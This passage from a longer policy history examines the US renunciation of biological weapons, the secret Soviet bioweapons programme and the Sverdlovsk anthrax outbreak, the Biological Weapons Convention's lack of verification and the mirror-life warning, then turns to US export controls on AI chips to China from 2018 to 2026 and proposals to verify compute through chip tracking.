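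The advisers also worried that biological weapons would spread to more countries. Few states could afford a nuclear arsenal, but a biological one would be much cheaper, and others might learn from American research how to build one. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, pressed this argument on Henry Kissinger. Because the United States had the strongest nuclear and conventional forces, it had good reason to discourage a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

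Nixon gave up less than the announcement suggested. The formal order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, treated chemical weapons separately, keeping them for deterrence and retaliation, and allowed research on biological defence. The decision eased public anger over chemical and biological warfare, which had grown after a nerve gas test apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah and American forces used tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam.

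American officials knew little about what the Soviet Union was doing with biological weapons, but this did not affect their reasoning. Nixon's advisers asked what such weapons would add to the forces America already had, and their answer was the same whether or not the Soviets had them. When Truman decided to build the hydrogen bomb, by contrast, he asked only whether the Russians could build one.

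### What the Convention bans and lacks

Britain, which had also given up its biological weapons, proposed a treaty that would ban them separately from chemical weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) points out that the two governments removed a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification from the British draft. The Soviet Union did not accept inspections on its territory in any arms agreement until the late 1980s, so it probably would not have signed a treaty that required them.

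The Convention took effect in March 1975 and now has 189 members, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The treaty's main obligations leave large gaps.

| What members must do | What the Convention lacks |
|---|---|
| Never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons | A ban on research, or on work with a protective or peaceful purpose |
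| Destroy any weapons they have, or convert them to peaceful use | A way to check that they have done so |
| Consult one another when problems arise | A duty to admit inspectors |
| Cooperate if the UN Security Council investigates a complaint | A way around the veto of a permanent member, such as the Soviet Union |

The Convention's main article does not mention the use of biological weapons, which the 1925 Geneva Protocol had already prohibited. According to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, members agreed in 1996 that use would also violate the Convention. They also promised to exchange information about their laboratories, but nobody verifies what they report.

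The exception for protective work makes the Convention especially hard to enforce. A laboratory that develops vaccines may handle the same pathogens as one that develops weapons, so an inspector would have to judge what the work was for. Vaynman and Volpe's theory would predict this difficulty, since military work is hard to recognise and biology has many civilian uses.

### The Soviet programme

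The Soviet Union began developing biological weapons in 1928. As Leitenberg notes, neither Germany nor the United States was then an enemy, and no other country had such a programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, links its origins to the epidemics that had devastated Russia during the First World War and the civil war. Rivalry with the United States can therefore explain the programme's growth but not its origin.

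At the end of 1971 the Communist Party's Central Committee approved the expansion. The new programme had four main parts, three under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and one under an organisation called Biopreparat. Biopreparat looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, but it reported to the 15th Directorate of the defence ministry. The Soviet Union's large civilian biotechnology industry made this cover believable.

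The Soviet Union had the largest biological weapons programme of any country in history, and it was illegal from 1975, when the 1972 ban took effect. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, describes a workforce of 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production, as well as a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the facilities were reserve factories, ready for a major war.

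### Why Soviet leaders expanded it

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, probably did more than any other scientist to win support for the expansion. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, partly because the state had suppressed genetics under Stalin. Ovchinnikov feared that new methods of genetic engineering would widen the gap. To get money for the field, he and his allies argued that the United States would use these methods to make weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same.

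In 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov reportedly sent the Central Committee a memorandum modelled on a physicist's earlier appeal to Stalin for nuclear weapons. He reportedly also said that the party would not pay for ten new medicines but would fully support one new weapon, though Zilinskas acknowledges that this remark may be apocryphal. Several scientists from the programme said that Ovchinnikov cared little about biological weapons and wanted influence and research money.

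The generals had their own reasons to agree. They thought the United States was ahead in strategic weapons, and they had fought border clashes with China in 1969. General Andrian Danilevich, an authority on Soviet strategy, recalled that the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. Many of the weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed expected China to be the target. The Soviet systems for delivering biological weapons could reach no part of the continental United States except Alaska, so the programme was poorly suited to matching an American threat.

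Soviet officials also doubted that the Americans had ended their biological weapons programme. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told Soviet weapons scientists at mandatory briefings that secret American work continued. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers knew better but did not necessarily correct the people below them. The military intelligence service had often exaggerated American strength to help win money for weapons.

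American deception made Soviet disbelief more reasonable. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information about chemical and biological weapons to Soviet intelligence. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that a secret offensive programme was still running. Nixon's national security staff found out only in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year, a few months before the Soviet leaders approved the expansion.

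In 2012 Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought the deception might have strengthened an existing Soviet belief, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. By 2014 Leitenberg had concluded from interviews that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. The available Central Committee papers never mention it, but they date from 1986 to 1992 and so reveal little about what leaders believed in 1971. Soviet intelligence failed to find the supposed American programme over the following twenty years, but the Soviet programme continued.

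All the Soviet documents on the original decision remain secret, and the scientists who later talked were not senior enough to have taken part in it. But their accounts agree that fear of the United States was useful to people with other aims. Ovchinnikov wanted to advance modern biology, and people at the programme's existing institutes wanted to keep them going. Rivalry made their case persuasive to the Politburo, so it probably contributed to the size of the programme, even though the United States had ended its own.

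A secret programme could not deter anyone, because a threat works only if the other side knows about it. Zilinskas believes Soviet planners gave up deterrence in exchange for surprise. They also had a good chance of keeping the programme secret, which he lists as one of six reasons for the decision. Because the Convention had no inspections, Soviet leaders could sign it and expand their existing programme at little risk.

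### The anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 68 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), an industrial city in the Urals that was closed to foreigners. That October, a Russian-language newspaper in West Germany reported a germ accident with an estimated death toll in the thousands. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the argument that followed through declassified American documents.

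The CIA at first found too little evidence to blame a weapons facility. Analysts then re-examined satellite pictures from that spring and saw what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city. They also learned that the Soviet defence minister had visited. By 1980 most of them believed that anthrax had escaped from the site. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and accused Washington of trying to spur the arms race.

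The CIA asked Meselson to examine the evidence, and he was not convinced. Much of it was second-hand, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. The US government was also accusing Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that Meselson helped discredit. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet scientists to present their account in the United States, and the following year he told the Senate that the evidence supported it.

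Meselson was wrong about the cause but right that only an investigation on the spot could settle it. He led a team to the city in June 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and returned in August 1993. The investigators examined preserved autopsy tissue, which showed that victims had inhaled the anthrax. They also interviewed families and mapped where each victim had lived and worked.

Most of the victims had been in a narrow zone that ran from the military site to the southern edge of the city, and animals had died farther south along the same line. Contaminated meat should have caused cases wherever people bought it. In a 1994 article in *Science*, summarised in the Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, the investigators explained that the zone matched the direction of a northerly wind that had blown shortly before the outbreak, and concluded that anthrax had escaped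 into the air from the site. People involved in the Soviet programme later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

The map did not prove that the Soviet Union had violated the Convention. Meselson's team thought the release was small enough to have come from defensive research, which the Convention permits. American weapons experts and a senior Soviet defector insisted that it was much larger. People inside the programme had to explain what the anthrax was for, because physical evidence could show only where it came from.

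### Defectors, an admission and failed inspections

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, he and another senior scientist who defected in 1992 revealed the programme's full scale. Satellites and spies had failed to uncover it for almost twenty years.

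Britain and the United States formally asked Moscow to end the programme in March 1990. Over the next sixteen months, their leaders and diplomats raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister up to fifteen times. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew. Leitenberg points out that military officials were also lying to Gorbachev, who was struggling to hold the Soviet Union together. But Gorbachev accepted inspections of nuclear missiles, so political weakness may not fully explain his denials.

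Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991. He wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that the tour convinced him the United States had no offensive programme. He defected in 1992. Access alone does not guarantee trust, since Petrovsky had remained suspicious after a similar tour in 1972, but it let a sceptical insider check what the KGB had told him.

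Boris Yeltsin, Russia's new president, had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region during the outbreak. In February 1992 he told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusations were true, and in May he said in public that a military accident had caused the deaths. He banned the programme and promised to dismiss the officers who had run it, but they kept their jobs.

After more defections, Russia signed a joint statement with the United States and Britain in September 1992 and agreed to open its military biological facilities. Russian negotiators then dragged out the talks over how to do so, and the three countries abandoned them in 1996. The defence ministry's three main biological laboratories never opened to outsiders. American and European aid programmes had more success with the civilian institutes, which needed money to convert to ordinary research. Foreign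 partners who paid for the conversion could see what the scientists were doing.

The Russian government later withdrew the admission, and under Vladimir Putin its official position has been that the Soviet Union did only defensive research. Zilinskas warned in 2016 that the closed laboratories might again support an offensive programme, but he had no direct evidence of one. Outsiders do not know whether the Soviet programme ever fully ended.

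### The end of the verification talks

Members of the Convention began negotiating a protocol in 1995 that would have added verification to the treaty. In March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, circulated a compromise text. The American ambassador Donald Mahley rejected it on 25 July, and the negotiations collapsed, as Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

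Mahley (2001) objected in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* that the protocol would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and that inspections would put national security and confidential business information at risk. This is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. The United States had more to lose from inspections than most countries because it had a large biotechnology industry and extensive defensive research.

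Before the United States rejected the protocol, the Arms Control Association argued that doing so would harm American security, since Washington itself considered biological weapons a serious threat. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, replied to those who blamed the United States that the talks would have reached an impasse anyway, because some states had wanted to weaken the Convention all along. That claim was never tested, because the American refusal ended the talks.

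Neither explanation depends much on great-power competition. US relations with Russia were fairly good in 2001, and Mahley's objections would have applied to inspectors from almost any country. The review conference that opened in November 2001 ended a year later, the first to end without a final declaration. Members agreed only to meet once a year until the next review conference in 2006. They have had a working group on strengthening the Convention since 2023, according to GCSP's *Operationalizing Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), but the Convention still has no inspection system.

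### Whether the American decision was right

Critics of unverified agreements can cite the Soviet programme as a warning. The Soviet Union signed the ban, violated it on an enormous scale and faced almost no consequences for many years. By the end of the 1980s several other countries had also decided to develop biological weapons, so the American example and the Convention had not stopped proliferation.

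The Soviet Union already had a biological weapons programme, and was planning to expand it, before it signed the 1972 treaty. If the treaty had required inspections, Soviet leaders would more likely have refused to sign than given up their weapons. The talks of the 1990s also show that a promise of access is not enough when the military decides where inspectors can go. Effective inspections might have exposed the programme earlier, but no government could have got the Soviet Union to accept them in 1972.

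Nixon's decision can be judged separately from the treaty. York's worst case for the hydrogen bomb assumed that the Soviets would ignore American restraint. They did ignore it with biological weapons, but the United States could still retaliate with nuclear weapons throughout. A stock of American biological weapons would have added little to that threat and would not have protected anyone from disease, which was the purpose of the defensive research Nixon kept.

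Continuing the American programme might also have helped the Soviet Union. Leitenberg found that nearly every line of research in the later Soviet programme had appeared in the American one before 1969, and that careless American publications had given Soviet scientists useful information. This supports the advisers' fear that other countries would learn from American work.

If the United States had been wrong to give up its germ arsenal, other countries would have suffered most of the harm. Soviet biological weapons threatened Europe and China, and Zilinskas thinks NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for an attack. Relying on nuclear deterrence also meant hoping the Soviet Union would believe that America would start a nuclear war over an outbreak whose origin might be uncertain. Better defences and intelligence would have reduced these dangers more than an American germ arsenal,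 so the decision to give it up still looks sound.

The United States' decision to give up biological weapons is only modest evidence that rivals can show restraint. The weapons worked and the Soviet Union wanted them, but the United States still had nuclear weapons, which were more powerful. A state would find it much harder to give up a technology if it had no nuclear weapons, or if it expected that technology to replace them.

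### Biotechnology and the warning about mirror life

Biotechnology is now part of the rivalry between the United States and China. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, argued in April 2025 that China had made the field a priority for twenty years and was close to dominating it. The commission said the United States had about three years to respond and asked the government to spend at least $15 billion over five years. It warned that if China made the decisive breakthrough first, the United States might never catch up.

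Ovchinnikov had also used a rival's lead in biology to win money for research, but in secret and for an illegal weapons programme. The commission wanted open investment, much of it in medicine, farming and industry. Its claim about a decisive breakthrough is harder to support, because new biological methods usually spread through publications and trained scientists, and the benefits depend on many separate products. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) that China has always supported a complete ban on biological weapons. The Soviet Union endorsed the same ban while running its illegal programme, so such statements are weak evidence of what any government is doing.

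Scientists have asked one another not to create mirror bacteria, which would be a new form of life. Many biological molecules exist in nature in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror bacterium would be made of the reversed forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread uncontrollably. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been trying to build a mirror cell but stopped.

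Researchers in other countries took up the warning, according to *Alerte à la biologie miroir* in CNRS Le journal, published by France's national research agency. The biologist John Glass said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. No one has yet made a mirror organism. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions in June 2026. Others have worked on ways to detect mirror life, as Nield (2026) describes in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*.

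Competition gives states little reason to ignore this warning. A mirror bacterium that spread uncontrollably would endanger its makers as much as their rivals, and nobody has identified a large advantage in making one first. In the RAND model, a state that gains nothing by finishing first has no reason to hurry, even if its rival does. The commission's argument applies to technologies that promise wealth or power, so a government could accept it in full and still ban mirror bacteria.

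Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that preventing mirror life is harder than the wide agreement against it suggests. The Biological Weapons Convention would forbid making a mirror bacterium as a weapon, but not making one out of curiosity. Mirror-image molecules could lead to better medicines, so any new rule would have to forbid the last steps towards a living mirror cell without banning the useful chemistry that comes before them. Laboratories in competing countries would also have to agree on where those steps begin.

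## Advanced computer chips, 2018–2026

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker that had broken American sanctions. ZTE could not build its products without American chips, and within weeks it stopped most of its operations. President Trump lifted the ban that summer in return for a large fine. ZTE survived, but both governments had seen how quickly a lack of chips could cripple a major Chinese company.

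Since then, the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. These export controls limit what a rival can build and leave American development free, so they are not self-restraint. Supporters argue that they could still make restraint easier, since a country with a longer lead has more time for precautions. Critics reply that the controls push China to race harder. Some researchers hope that governments could one day use chips to check whether others are keeping an agreement on AI.

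### Who makes AI chips

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, many of which can run at the same time. AI chips do thousands of them at once. They need very fast memory so that they don't sit idle waiting for data, and fast links to each other because thousands of chips have to work on the same model. Only a few companies can supply each part of such a system.

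| Product | Main suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designs | Nvidia and AMD (United States) | Huawei and others design their own |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC makes less advanced chips in smaller numbers |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Chinese companies are trying to catch up |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | ASML has never sold one to China |

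EUV machines print with light of a much shorter wavelength than older machines use. SMIC can make fairly advanced chips without them, but it has to print the finest layers in several passes, which costs more and spoils more chips.

The United States makes only some of these products, but it claims authority over foreign goods that depend on American technology. In 2020 it used this authority to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. It still needs the Dutch and Japanese governments to cooperate in restricting sales of chipmaking machines, much as Leo Szilard needed physicists in Paris to withhold their fission research.

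### The controls since 2022

For years American policy was to stay a couple of generations ahead of rivals in important technologies. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, abandoned this "sliding scale" in September 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he described a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership" and said that in advanced chips the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the equipment to make them.

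Regulators judged which chips were too powerful mainly by total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. The 2022 rule set the limit at 4,800 but covered only chips with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower links and almost the same processing power.

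The government closed this gap in October 2023. It also required a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated, as *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory to the export controls. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled some model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

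In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits. It allowed sales again in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the much stronger H200, with 25 percent going to the government.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate score | Sales to China |
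|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | Barred since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800, with slower links | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Blocked in April 2025, allowed again in July |
| H200 | 15,800, with more memory than the H100 | Possible with a licence since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | Barred |

The H200 uses the same processor as the H100, so the United States was now willing to sell China a better version of a chip it had barred in 2022. Blackwell is one generation newer. In practice the administration had returned to something like the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned.

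The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened H200 sales to China on several conditions. Sellers had to show that American customers would not have to wait, and they could ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as they had shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could have shipped half a million to China. By comparison, American officials thought Huawei could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. An independent American laboratory also had to test the chips' performance, and Chinese buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

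### Chips in other countries

The controls had always let Chinese companies use restricted chips by renting them in data centres abroad. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

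The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. Developers of the largest models use tens of thousands of chips, so the rule covers any serious training project. It counts linked data centres together to keep companies from splitting a project among several sites. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The government also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempted many American-owned buyers there.

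The Commerce Department seemed keen to distance itself from its own rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" has been the US government's term for AI in general since September 2026.) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. The department was also facing criticism over smuggling, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department respond.

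Congress wants to make the controls harder for a president to relax. Three such measures are in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) summarises them in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
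| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, and give allies 150 days to match American controls |

A senior House Republican released the text of the defense bill on 8 December. In Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026), a former Biden official said that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act but that it would still stop exports of several critical tools China can now buy. The idea of controls is popular. *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (IANS, 2026) reports a December poll by the Ronald Reagan Institute in which 64 percent of Americans thought chip policy should mainly keep China from gaining a military advantage in AI, while 24 percent preferred to let American companies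 sell abroad.

### How China has replied

China was already spending heavily on chips before the United States restricted them. In 2014 it created a national investment fund for the industry with about 139 billion yuan. A second fund in 2019 had 204 billion, and a third in 2024 had 344 billion (about $47 billion). The increase after the 2022 controls was larger than the one before, but the funds were already growing quickly.

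Huawei and SMIC have benefited most. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, which surprised many people in Washington. TSMC had started mass-producing 7-nanometre chips in 2018. Huawei's AI chips use similar manufacturing methods.

China has also discouraged its companies from buying American chips that Washington was willing to sell. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained tracking devices or a "back door", which Nvidia denied. The regulators later pressed companies to avoid it. By December 2026 Nvidia had also stopped selling its licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China, where it had earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the previous quarter.

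China's strongest means of retaliation is its control over critical minerals. It processes most of the world's rare earths, which are essential for powerful magnets, and most of the world's gallium, which goes into radar and fast electronics. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium. In December 2024, a day after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, Beijing banned exports of both minerals to the United States.

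The two governments came closest to a wider economic break in the autumn of 2025. On 29 September the United States extended several of its blacklists to companies at least 50 percent owned by firms already on them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% "Affiliates Rule"* (2025). Ten days later China announced worldwide controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi then agreed to suspend both measures for a year, and China promised licences for gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*.

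The United States and China succeeded in restraining their economic retaliation against each other, though this put no limit on AI. The restraint worked because each government could quickly hurt the other and easily see whether the other had kept its word. In July 2026 Beijing denounced chip curbs under consideration in Congress as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

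### How far behind China is

China is much further behind in chips than in AI models. Its manufacturers reached 7 nanometres about five years after TSMC, and without EUV machines they have struggled to make more advanced chips in large volumes. By contrast, Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on important benchmarks, according to the German broadcaster DW.

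Chinese developers have not had to rely on Chinese chips, so the small gap in models does not prove that the controls failed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and of using more of them in Thailand. He also said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's model, a technique called distillation. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The accusation comes from a government with an interest in the matter, but according to Chen's *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (2026), Moonshot was seeking more Blackwell chips that month for a larger model.

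Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025) estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate would be 70 percent of the most that American officials expected Huawei to produce in 2025. The Information has reported more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China in a case involving a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. According to Gioino (2026) in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted that some of its chips had ended up in China but said the company had not known.

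The new rule on overseas data centres may do more to slow China. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Z.AI has already missed its November date for a model with about 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the restrictions on computing power and distillation as a serious threat to the whole industry.

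If Moonshot went from releasing a model every six months to every twelve, its average lag behind the frontier would grow by only three months, because its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. This assumes that each new model still came as close to the frontier as before. The lag would grow more if a shortage of chips also made each model weaker. Z.AI says a new design lets a model of 750 billion parameters match others three or four times as large. If that is right, better methods could make up for some of the missing chips.

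### Whether the controls bought time for safety

The case for controls as a safety measure depends on whether the leader uses its lead to be safer. When capabilities are public in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 can maintain a safety level of 0.4 (the lead divided by enmity). Doubling the lead would raise that level to 0.8. But if the controls that widened the lead also doubled enmity, the level would stay at 0.4.

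The leader must also be willing to give up some of its lead. Sullivan's 2022 goal of the largest possible lead left little room for that, because it set no point at which the United States would be far enough ahead to slow down. Sullivan later argued that a stronger technological position would give the United States more leverage to negotiate agreements on AI risks. That is possible, but a lead can also make a government less willing to negotiate, as the American lead in MIRVs did.

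No American chip rule has required developers to use the extra time for safety. The conditions on the H200 protect American buyers and military security but do not address AI safety. The AI Diffusion Rule treated the weights of some models as sensitive goods, which might have encouraged companies to protect them from theft, but the November 2026 rule removed that control. Some laboratories have taken precautions of their own. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) mentions that Chinese delays might give American companies more time to keep professional customers and develop profitable services.

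The exceptions to the controls also suggest that safety was not the main aim. Selling China half a million powerful chips for a quarter of the proceeds would have been strange if officials had believed every month of delay was vital for avoiding a catastrophe. The November rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses videos or products for users. This makes sense if the aim is to protect a military and economic lead without losing too much business.

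Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended selling the H20 as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Sales would also take customers away from Huawei. The argument is reasonable, and Nvidia has often made it, but Beijing has tried to turn companies away from the H20, which suggests that it will not accept such dependence for long. Nvidia also had a large financial interest. In 2025 it lobbied successfully, with White House support, against a bill to restrict chip sales, and Senator Jim Banks said it had spent $5 million on the effort. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked at the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 why the government had let Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put profits ahead of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

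Rivalry explains why two administrations from different parties imposed controls and why Congress wants to write them into law, but not why the government loosened them in 2025. Company revenue, the government's share of it and China's hold on rare earths better explain those decisions.

### Whether they made China race harder

Jervis's security dilemma predicts that China would respond to the controls by trying harder to build its own chips. Sullivan replies that Chinese leaders had already made this a top priority and were spending enormous sums on it. The dates support him, since China set up its first national chip fund eight years before the October 2022 rule. Before Sullivan took office, ZTE's near-collapse had also given Beijing another reason to seek independence.

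The Chinese government wanted independence from foreign chips before the US export controls, but Chinese AI companies had little reason to choose a slower Huawei chip over one from Nvidia. The controls gave Huawei customers who had no alternative, and their purchases helped pay for its next chips. The controls probably made Chinese companies more committed to their government's goal.

In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) found that after the United States imposed export controls on some Chinese companies, American suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not target. The affected suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value, and the controls cost American companies money they could have spent on research. The study does not show whether the controls made Chinese companies more inventive.

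Better evidence on that point comes from China's own restrictions. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) found that after China limited exports of rare earths, industries elsewhere that depended on them increased both their innovation and their exports. Chinese chip users have a similar incentive, but their task is harder because nobody has found a cheap substitute for an EUV machine, whereas an engineer can often redesign a motor to use less of a scarce metal. Chinese AI companies have had more success in making their software efficient, so they need fewer chips.

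Controls can therefore slow a rival for several years and still make it more capable in the long run. Whether that is worthwhile depends on when the most dangerous AI arrives. People who expect it within five years will care mostly about the delay, while those who expect it in twenty will care more about China becoming able to make all its own chips.

### Chips as a means of verification

AI programs belong in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone", but the chips they run on are easier to monitor. Only a few factories can make the best chips, and large numbers of these chips are difficult to hide. A Blackwell chip uses about a kilowatt, so a hundred thousand of them need at least 100 megawatts of electricity, as much as a small city. Satellites can find a data centre of that size, as they once found the radars of missile defence systems.

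The Chip Security Act would create some of the tools an agreement would need. One option is for a chip to prove its location by answering a coded message from a trusted computer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer comes back within 4 milliseconds, the signal took at most 2 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 400 kilometres of that computer. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can make it seem closer only by stealing the chip's secret code and answering from another machine. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it would require many cloud companies outside the United States to use software that lets the US government track their chips.

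The bill's inspection rules are weaker. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines a version that would let the Commerce Department choose "periodic" visits instead of electronic tracking and take up to a year to impose any requirement. Rehman, who has no background in law, points out that owners could move smuggled chips before an expected visit. Nuclear inspectors deal with this problem by arriving at random or with little notice.

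Inspectors also can't tell what a chip is doing just from knowing where it is. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that each chip occasionally save a record of the model in its memory. The developer would keep a history of how it trained the model, and inspectors would compare that history with records from randomly chosen chips. If a developer used 1 percent of its chips for a forbidden project, inspectors would need to examine only 300 to have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. But they could only choose from chips they knew about, and smuggling on the scale that Grunewald and Fist describe would leave large numbers outside the system.

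Export controls have helped this kind of verification by making governments and companies count chips more carefully. But they can also harm it, because they encourage China to build its own chips, which would not contain American tracking systems and might come from factories that no foreigner has seen. China's suspicion of the H20 suggests that it would reject any security device that only the United States controlled. The American bills are meant to catch Chinese buyers, and would give China no way to check what American companies do with far larger numbers of chips. An agreement would need devices that both countries could examine and inspections that both would accept on their own territory.

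## Frontier AI in the United States and China, 2017–2026

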